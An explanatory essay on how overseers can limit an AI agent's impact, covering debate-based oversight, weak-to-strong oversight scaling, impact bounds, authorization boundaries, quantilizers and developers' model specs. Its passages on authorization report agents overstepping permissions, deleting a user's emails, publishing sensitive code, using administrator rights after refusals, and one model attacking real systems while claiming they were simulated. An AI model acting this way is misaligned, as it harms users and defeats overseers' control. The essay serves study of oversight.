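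But the agent might know that the plan cannot work and still not know which half contains the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this difficulty, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Its example is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that this number isn't prime, but finding its factors is impractical. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and say of each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false but can't tell which. An agent could defend a false minimum in the same way, by dividing all possible plans into groups and saying of each group that it contains no gentler plan.

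One proposal is a debate between a prover and an estimator. The prover breaks the claim into parts, and the estimator gives a probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. This continues until a human judges the final part. The prover gains by identifying errors in the estimates, so the estimator doesn't have to find the flaw in the claim. If one of ten groups of plans contains a lower-impact plan and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each group a 10% chance of containing it, and the prover will struggle to find an estimate that is clearly wrong.

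Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the prover's best strategy in this game is to give the correct answer almost all the time. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in an earlier version's main theorem. The theorem applies to questions whose correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof of manageable length. Some true minimums probably have no such proof. The prover must also be able to answer every smaller question that its argument raises, and training must lead the two systems to their best strategies.

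The argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors in its parts have only a limited effect on the conclusion. If each part is wrong at most 1% of the time, the conclusion must be wrong at most ρ% of the time, for some constant ρ. For example, ρ is 4 for the claim that most studies support a drug, if two thirds of them do. A claim about a minimum is more fragile, because a single plan with less impact disproves it. If an agent divides the possible plans into ten groups, and each has a 1% chance of containing such a plan, the whole claim can have a 10% chance of being false, so ρ is 10, the highest value possible for an argument with ten parts.

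A high ρ increases the computing needed for the guarantee. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, where d is the number of levels in the argument. Dividing a million plans into ten groups at each of six levels gives a reward of 1/10<sup>7</sup>. The guarantee is meaningful only if the estimator's errors reduce the reward by less than this. The theorem's limit on the estimator's computing grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, here a factor of 10<sup>14</sup>, so checking the million plans one at a time would take far less computing. The estimator might need much less than the limit in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any saving for claims that depend on a long list of alternatives.

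If an argument isn't stable, a dishonest prover still cannot win on average, but an honest one may also lose, so the overseer would reject some true minimums.

### How far a weaker overseer can reach

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used games between language models to estimate how often a weaker system can successfully oversee a stronger one. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. For each game, they estimated the chance that an overseer could control a system rated 400 points higher. The overseer could work up to that system in steps, checking a slightly stronger system and then relying on it to check the next.

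| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | pick the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | work out which player is the secret opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The estimates were even lower for stronger systems. Intermediate systems help only if every check in the chain succeeds. Three independent checks that each succeed 80% of the time all succeed only about 51% of the time.

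Debate did best because more capable judges were more accurate, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. But even 51.7% is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time on a single question.

None of these games involved judging a minimum. Finding a hidden flaw is the most similar to refuting a claimed minimum, since one discovery is enough, and the estimate for that game was only 10%. Confirming a minimum would probably be harder.

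The figures are a rough guide to real oversight because the models are now old, the hidden flaws were simpler than real ones, and the escapes were role-play. The debate figure also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues note that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge. The results for hidden flaws are somewhat encouraging for overseers, because the working flaws of more capable models were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. The more capable models won more often because more of their flaws worked.

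Weaker overseers can sometimes restrain a stronger agent without knowing its minimum, as Overman and Bayati showed with a deliberately misaligned coding agent.

### Upper and lower bounds

An overseer who can't find the exact minimum may still be able to place it within a range. Any method that the agent can reliably use gives an upper bound U, because the minimum cannot be higher than that method's impact. A proof that no method has an impact below some level gives a lower bound L. If the agent chose a policy with an impact of x, then

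$$x - U \;\le\; \text{excess} \;\le\; x - L.$$

Pandey gives an example from AES, a widely used encryption standard. Since 2001, researchers have reduced the smallest known circuit for one part of AES from 108 gates to 88, most recently with the help of OpenAI's models. Nobody knows whether 88 is close to the minimum. The only known lower bound is 32, because each of the circuit's 32 outputs needs its own gate. If impact is the number of gates, a new circuit with 100 gates has an excess of at least 12 gates and at most 68.

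An overseer needs only an upper bound on the minimum impact to show that an agent did more than it needed to. A rival can lower that bound by finding a plan with less impact that the agent could carry out, and the bound stays valid even if the agent is hiding other methods. The overseer needs a lower bound to show that the agent did not do too much, and a hidden method can invalidate that bound. On the small map, both bounds appeared to be 5, but the true minimum was 3, so only the upper bound was valid.

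The overseer can make the lower bound safer by allowing for steps that it doesn't know about. Suppose it is sure only that every step has an impact of at least 1. Every route from s to t has at least one step, so the lower bound is 1, and the range from 1 to 5 contains the true minimum. If the agent takes the old route, the overseer can conclude that the excess, which is actually 2, is between 0 and 4.

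The overseer can do better if a software agent can act only through a fixed set of commands, because the overseer can list them all without knowing what the agent is clever enough to do with them. If the overseer also knows what each command does, it can look for a proof that no sequence of commands completes the task with an impact below L. Such a proof would cover sequences that the overseer would never think of and, because it uses the physical reading of "able", sequences that the agent could never find. Including the latter can make L lower than necessary, but L remains valid. The certificates of Dold and colleagues are suitable because they work for any B. If it takes too much computation to prove that no sequence completes the task with an impact below 12, the overseer can try to prove it for 8.

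The remaining uncertainty matters more when the bounds are far apart. Robot C has an impact of 12 if it lifts the tiles. If the bounds on its minimum are 2 and 4, its excess is between 8 and 10, and few owners would bother to find the exact figure. If the bounds are 1 and 12, the excess could be anything from 0 to 11, and the owner has to decide how much impact to allow without knowing how much is necessary.

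## Setting the allowance by something other than the agent's own skill

An owner who can't find out how much impact a job needs can base the allowance on the least impact that a *reference agent*, a fixed standard performer such as a competent plumber, would need to do it. Another option is an *authorization boundary*, a list of the changes that the user permits regardless of what the agent is able to do. The owner could also start with a tiny allowance and raise it in small steps, or limit the agent to actions that trusted people take.

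The table applies each rule as a hard limit to the blocked drain. The reference plumber would lift the tiles, which has an impact of 12. The owner permits lifting the tiles and opening the hatch, and won't raise a budget above 15.

| Rule | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C | What the overseer must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own minimum | breaks the floor (limit 40) | lifts the tiles (limit 12) | uses the hatch (limit 3) | every method the robot has |
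| Plumber's minimum | stays in its dock (limit 12) | lifts the tiles (limit 12) | tiles or hatch (limit 12) | what a plumber could do |
| Lower of the two | stays in its dock (limit 12) | lifts the tiles (limit 12) | uses the hatch (limit 3) | both of the above |
| Authorization boundary | declines, or asks | lifts the tiles | tiles or hatch | which changes the owner accepts |
| Budget raised in steps | stays in its dock | acts when the budget reaches 12 | acts when the budget reaches 3 | how far harmless plans are from disastrous ones |
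| Sampling from trusted plumbers | stays in its dock | lifts the tiles | hatch, almost always | how trusted plumbers behave |

Every rule except the first protects the floor from robot A. Those rules differ mainly in how they treat robot C and in what someone has to find out beforehand.

### A competent plumber as the standard

If the plumber P is the reference agent, every robot's allowance is N(P), calculated with the same impact measure and 95% threshold. The allowance doesn't change when a manufacturer updates a robot, because the plumber's skills stay the same. A less skilled robot doesn't get a larger allowance, so if it can't do the job within N(P), it has to decline it or get better tools.

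The rule allows stronger robots to do more unnecessary damage. Robot C is allowed to lift the tiles, which does 9 points more damage than necessary. If a later version could clear the drain with an impact of 1, it could do 11 points of unnecessary damage without penalty.

Taking the lower of N(P) and the robot's own minimum removes this slack, but it brings back the figure that the overseer may be unable to compute. A workable compromise is to use U, the lowest impact of any method that somebody has shown the robot can use reliably:

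$$\text{allowance} = \min\{N(P),\, U\}.$$

While nobody knows about the hatch, U is 12 and robot C may lift the tiles. Once a rival or a curious customer demonstrates the hatch, the allowance falls to 3. The plumber's figure also limits how much a robot can gain by hiding its skill. If each robot's allowance were its own minimum, robot C could raise its allowance from 3 to 40 by passing itself off as robot A. Under the compromise, it could raise it only to 12.

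An overseer can watch plumbers to learn how much damage they do, but not the least they could do. Few researchers have collected comparable data on the tasks given to AI agents. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, three people attempted 29 of the benchmark's office tasks, and they mostly asked before acting when a request was ambiguous. The study was too small to set an allowance, and it followed each person only as far as their first decision.

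Every robot's allowance also depends on which plumber is chosen as the reference. It would be 3 with a specialist whose narrow tools fit the hatch, and 40 with a handyman who owns only a hammer. The period matters too, because a faster robot uses a per-drain allowance more often. If a plumber clears four drains a day at 12 each, the daily total is 48, and a robot with that total as its daily allowance could lift tiles four times or use the hatch 16 times.

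The rule is least useful for work that no person does, such as reading every contract in a company overnight or watching a million network connections at once. More capable agents will probably take on more of this work. An overseer could imagine a large team of people doing it, but the resulting allowance would depend heavily on how careful the imaginary team was.

### A list of permitted changes

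An authorization boundary replaces the number with a set. *Task Success Is Not Enough* compares the changes an agent made, W, with those the user explicitly permitted and a few that the request implies:

$$\text{unauthorized changes} = W \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}}).$$

The backslash means "except for those in". If the result is empty, the agent stayed inside the boundary, however large the permitted changes were. If the owner permitted lifting the tiles, robot C may lift them even though using the hatch would do less damage. But it may not move a chair into the hall, even if that is harmless, unless the owner also permitted moving furniture.

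The only implied permission in the benchmark is to mark an email as read when the agent also replies to it, forwards it or files it away. In one task, a user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a software fault. Four of the eleven models also commented on a linked internal ticket, which was outside the boundary. A thoughtful human assistant might have done the same, so a standard based on a reference agent could allow the comment.

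People often find it hard to say where the boundary lies. The three annotators who checked a sample of changes answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings. The majority disagreed with the benchmark only by being more lenient, approving 6 of the 58 changes the benchmark had flagged and rejecting none of the 48 it had allowed.

Under this rule, lack of skill doesn't entitle a weak agent to more impact, but the agent can ask for permission. If the building is about to flood, the owner can tell robot A to break the floor, so nobody has to write an exception for emergencies in advance. The difficulty with strong agents is that their old permissions become broader as they gain skill. Permission to run commands on a server lets an agent that can write its own programs do far more than one that knows only three commands.

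More skilled agents don't seem more likely to stay within their authorization. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) presents AuthorizationBench, a set of tasks based on documented cases, in which agents can take either an authorized or an unauthorized route. In 6,864 runs with four models, agents took at least one unauthorized action 19.2% of the time. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model, reasoning effort and surrounding software. The tasks are designed to tempt agents, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Across the 24 combinations, task completion did not correlate with overstepping, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). More reasoning had no consistent effect either. It made GPT-5.6 Sol overstep less and Claude Sonnet 5 overstep more.

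Agents overstepped at similar rates whether direct harm followed (17.9%) or not (20.8%), so a measure that counted only harm would overlook many violations. SmarterArticles describes a case that one of the tasks is based on. An agent had permission to consult a developers' forum about an error, but it posted a reply from the user's account and published sensitive code in the process. Doing so might also have fixed the error.

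Writing the boundary into the agent's instructions is not enough to enforce it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and to take no action without approval. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction was apparently lost when the software compressed the mail to fit the model's working memory. The agent began deleting emails. *When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) proposes that whenever the task changes materially, the system surrounding the agent should decide whether a new action is permitted. If robot C found the hatch painted shut, cutting it open would be a new task, and the robot would have to wait for the owner's answer even if it considered the cutting part of the job.

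Asking the user seems to help, but the evidence is not very strong. In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't, but agents that ask may also be more careful in other ways. Questions also take time. On the clear tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made the fewest unauthorized changes, stopped with an unnecessary question in 17.3% of runs, compared with 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Having the agent list its intended changes first lowered success by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but it clearly reduced unauthorized changes in only one of three models.

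More basically, users can't judge whether to permit methods they have never heard of. An owner who doesn't know about the hatch won't put it on the list, so robot C has to lift the tiles and do four times the damage. If the owner instead permits "whatever it takes", there is no limit. The owner also can't give permission on behalf of the neighbour whose ceiling is under the drain.

### Raising a budget in small steps

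The owner could instead start the robot with a budget of 1 and raise it to 2, then 3, and so on until the drain is clear. Robot C acts at 3, robot B at 12 and robot A at 40. Without a ceiling, the budget stops at each robot's own minimum, rounded up to the next step. Nobody has to calculate that minimum, but robot A still breaks the floor. To prevent that, the owner has to set a ceiling from another source, such as the plumber's figure. The procedure also relies on the robot acting as soon as it can. A robot that preferred the hammer because it is quick, and expected the budget to keep rising, might wait for 40.

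Turner's main concern was that a budget might jump past the reasonable plans and reach a catastrophic one. In his analysis, the agent picks the plan with the highest value of

$$\text{score} - \frac{\text{impact}}{R},$$

where raising R makes the agent bolder. This is the earlier penalty with λ equal to 1/R. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, that reasonable plans score between 0.6 and 0.9 with an impact of at most 5, and that every catastrophic plan has an impact of at least 50.

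The best reasonable plan is worth at least 0.9 − 5/R. Once R reaches 5/0.3, or about 16.7, that is at least 0.6, so the agent has no reason to choose a plan that scores less than 0.6. A catastrophic plan is worth at most 1 − 50/R, which is negative while R is below 50, so the agent would rather do nothing. An owner who raises R slowly will therefore see a reasonable plan by the time R reaches about 16.7, and won't see a catastrophic one while R is below 50.

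The gap between these settings is the *buffer*. If catastrophes can appear only at 1 + α times the setting that guarantees a reasonable plan, the buffer is α. Here 50/16.7 = 3, so α is 2. Turner's criterion gives the general condition:

$$\frac{\text{least impact of a catastrophic plan}}{\text{largest impact of a reasonable plan}} \;\ge\; \frac{1+\alpha}{\text{range of reasonable scores}}.$$

In the example, the left side is 50/5 = 10 and the range is 0.3, which again gives α = 2. The owner needs only rough estimates of three quantities and doesn't have to list any plans.

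Greater skill can shrink the buffer. The proof that new skills cannot raise the least impact of a successful plan also applies to the least impact of a catastrophic one. Suppose that an upgrade lowers the impact of the reasonable plans from 5 to 1, but also lets the agent cause a catastrophe with an impact of 5 instead of 50.

| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Largest impact of a reasonable plan | 5 | 1 |
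| Least impact of a catastrophic plan | 50 | 5 |
| A reasonable plan appears by | R = 16.7 | R = 3.3 |
| A catastrophe is possible from | R = 50 | R = 5 |
| Buffer α | 2 | 0.5 |

The upgraded agent can do the job with a fifth of the impact, but the owner has much less room for error. Before the upgrade, the owner could safely double R at each step, since doubling a setting below 16.7 gives less than 33.4. After it, doubling could take R from 3.2 to 6.4, past the point where a catastrophe becomes possible. Keeping the old setting would be worse, because 16.7 is more than three times that point. The owner has to start again from a very low R after every upgrade that matters, but may not know which upgrades matter.

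The buffer is also only a ratio, so it doesn't tell the owner where to start. Turner suggested starting with the impact of making one paperclip and increasing the allowance by that amount at each step. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the agent can instead use the smallest nonzero impact among 50 similar small actions, in case making a paperclip has more impact than it appears to. That essay also shows how a budget for each plan can fail to limit the total impact. An agent that would never plan to press a button that incurs a penalty more than five times might still press it indefinitely if each press achieved less than expected and the agent then made a new plan. Turner's fix was to keep counting the penalties from earlier presses.

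All this assumes that the impact measure gives every catastrophe a high reading. If a plan such as Arbital's murderous cancer cure has a reading of 0, no setting of R is safe. The owner must also be able to recognize a good result and stop there. If the harm is slow or hidden, a budget that is already too high will seem to work well.

### Sampling from trusted behaviour

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* limits how far an agent may depart from ordinary behaviour. MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, summarises the method in *New paper* (2015). The designer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as everything people might do, weighted by how likely they are to do it. The agent ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

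If q is 0.1, the agent chooses among a tenth of the trusted distribution, so no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was in that distribution. Expected harm can't rise more than tenfold either, as long as harm is never negative. For any q, the limit is 1/q times the trusted distribution's expected harm. According to MIRI, no other strategy with the same limit achieves a higher expected score.

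Suppose that in 1,000 drain jobs, trusted plumbers lifted the tiles 600 times (an impact of 12) and used the hatch 399 times (an impact of 3). In the remaining job, somebody poured in an acid that ate through the building's pipes, with an impact of 2,000. The plumbers' average impact is 10.4. Robot C can use all three methods, but it measures only damage to the floor, so its reading for the acid is 0. A robot that minimized the reading would use the acid every time.

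| q | Chance of the acid | Average reading | Average true impact | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the plumbers) | 0.1% | 8.40 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.25% | 2.99 | 8.0 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 2.97 | 23 | 104 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 2.70 | 203 | 1,040 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0 | 2,000 | 10,400 |

With q at 0.4, the robot does less damage on average than the plumbers, even though its impact measure is badly flawed. As q drops below 0.4, the measure's readings keep improving while the true impact rises. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, describes this danger, in which a designer adjusts the level of risk to get what looks like better performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

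A weak robot may sample a method it can't carry out. If robot A does nothing whenever this happens, the floor is safe but the drain stays blocked. Filtering such methods out of the record before sampling can be much worse. If robot A could pour from a bottle but couldn't lift tiles, the acid would be the only plumber's method left, and the robot would use it every time. The guarantee would then apply to the filtered record, whose average impact is 2,000.

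A strong robot gives up much of its advantage. If robot C discovered a method with an impact of 1 that no plumber had ever used, it would never choose that method.

The limit also weakens when the agent makes many separate choices. With q at 0.1, each decision can multiply the chance of a bad sequence by ten, so after six decisions a bad sequence could be a million times more likely than it is for the people the agent copies. Drawing one complete plan at the start avoids this, but the agent can then react to surprises only in ways the plan already covers. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

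MIRI points out that a quantilizer will rarely build a helper that ignores the limit if doing so would be bizarre under the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds other agents. MIRI's point is fairly reassuring for plumbing but less so for programming, where trusted people build automated helpers all the time.

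The trusted distribution itself may be the hardest part. Nobody has a complete record of what good people would do in every situation, so a designer would probably train a model to imitate them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines a closely related method, common in training language models, that penalizes an agent for straying from such an imitation. In an unfamiliar situation, a suitably cautious imitation can't rule out actions that the people would never take, and a capable agent can exploit the probability it still gives those actions. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 can make an action up to ten times as likely, which is harmless for pouring acid if the trusted distribution matches plumbers who would never do it, since ten times 0 is still 0. But if an imitation of those plumbers puts the probability at 1 in 1,000, the quantilizer may pour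 acid once in every 100 jobs.

More data helps surprisingly little because simple new situations keep turning up, as developers of self-driving cars have found. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model against an imitation of this kind, and the model exploited the weakness, with bad but not catastrophic results. They suggest using an imitation that asks for help when it is unsure, but they could not yet test this because the exact method takes too much computing. But if an imitation were so accurate that it predicted the one thing a particular plumber would do, there would be nothing to rank, and the robot could do no better than that plumber.

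### What developers write for deployed agents

The companies that build language models have mostly written their rules in words instead of setting a measured limit on impact. This avoids the loopholes an agent could find in a measure, but leaves more to the model's judgement.

OpenAI's Model Spec is closest to an authorization boundary, with a reference agent for cases the boundary doesn't cover. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for foreseeable consequences. Acting with care includes following relevant professional norms, which is roughly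 the plumber's standard.

Some of the new wording addresses failures agents have already shown. Mowshowitz quotes a rule that the model should treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task shows signs of being a simulation. That rule would have applied to Claude Mythos 5, which attacked real systems while insisting they were simulated. Another new rule is that the model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, a loophole that also existed in AUP.

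Limiting side effects is about more than respecting the user's wishes. The previous version of the document listed it among the ways to make a model's mistakes less damaging (OpenAI, 2025). A model that touches fewer things has fewer chances to break them, even when it has misjudged its own skill. This makes it more worrying that a user can now switch the principle off, though Mowshowitz reports that, according to an AI model he consulted, nothing changes in practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. An instruction to control side effects doesn't settle whether robot C may lift the tiles when the owner is in a hurry.

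Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on a reference agent. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. The January 2026 version suggests that Claude ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for differences in its circumstances and capabilities. If adjusting means using extra skill to do less damage, this is similar to taking the lower of the plumber's minimum and the robot's own. Under the constitution, it is also better for Claude to report that it can't do a task than to subvert a safeguard. The weakness of such a standard is that the model itself has to imagine the professional and judge the differences. A model that persuades itself that its surroundings are fake can presumably also persuade itself that a good professional would carry on.

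Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models is the strictest of the three about finishing tasks. THE Journal reported in September 2026, in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The model can't exceed its authorization even when the task requires it. The definition of necessary impact leaves out the option of stopping, but Microsoft's rule always allows it and sometimes requires it. Robot A would report that it can't clear the drain within its permissions, and the agents that used administrator rights after a refusal would have had to report the refusal.

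The code can protect only what its rules mention, and a model that follows them may still do far more damage than necessary. There is no evidence about how models behave under the draft, because Microsoft had not yet used it in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Little independent advice is available to these companies. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) is meant to provide some, and lists eight open problems in writing such documents.

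### The case for keeping the agent's own minimum

All the alternatives take their standard from people: what a plumber could do, what an owner would permit, what an owner would recognize as a good result, or what trusted workers have done before. These standards work well for familiar jobs like fixing drains. But suppose an agent has to replace the control software of a national power grid without interrupting the supply, a job no human team has ever done in one night. There is no competent professional to compare the agent with and no record to sample from, and the grid's managers can't write a sensible list of permissions for methods they don't understand. One of the methods available to the agent would still have the least impact.

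The agent's own minimum is also the only limit that rules out all avoidable damage. If the agent could do the work with an impact of 3 and a human team would have needed 300, a limit based on the human team lets the agent do a hundred times the necessary damage. The managers have good reason to want the impact kept to 3, since they bought a very capable agent partly for its precision.

They can't confirm the figure, but they could reward rival systems for finding less damaging plans and use the best result as an upper bound. They would then have to decide whether the new software is worth that much damage.
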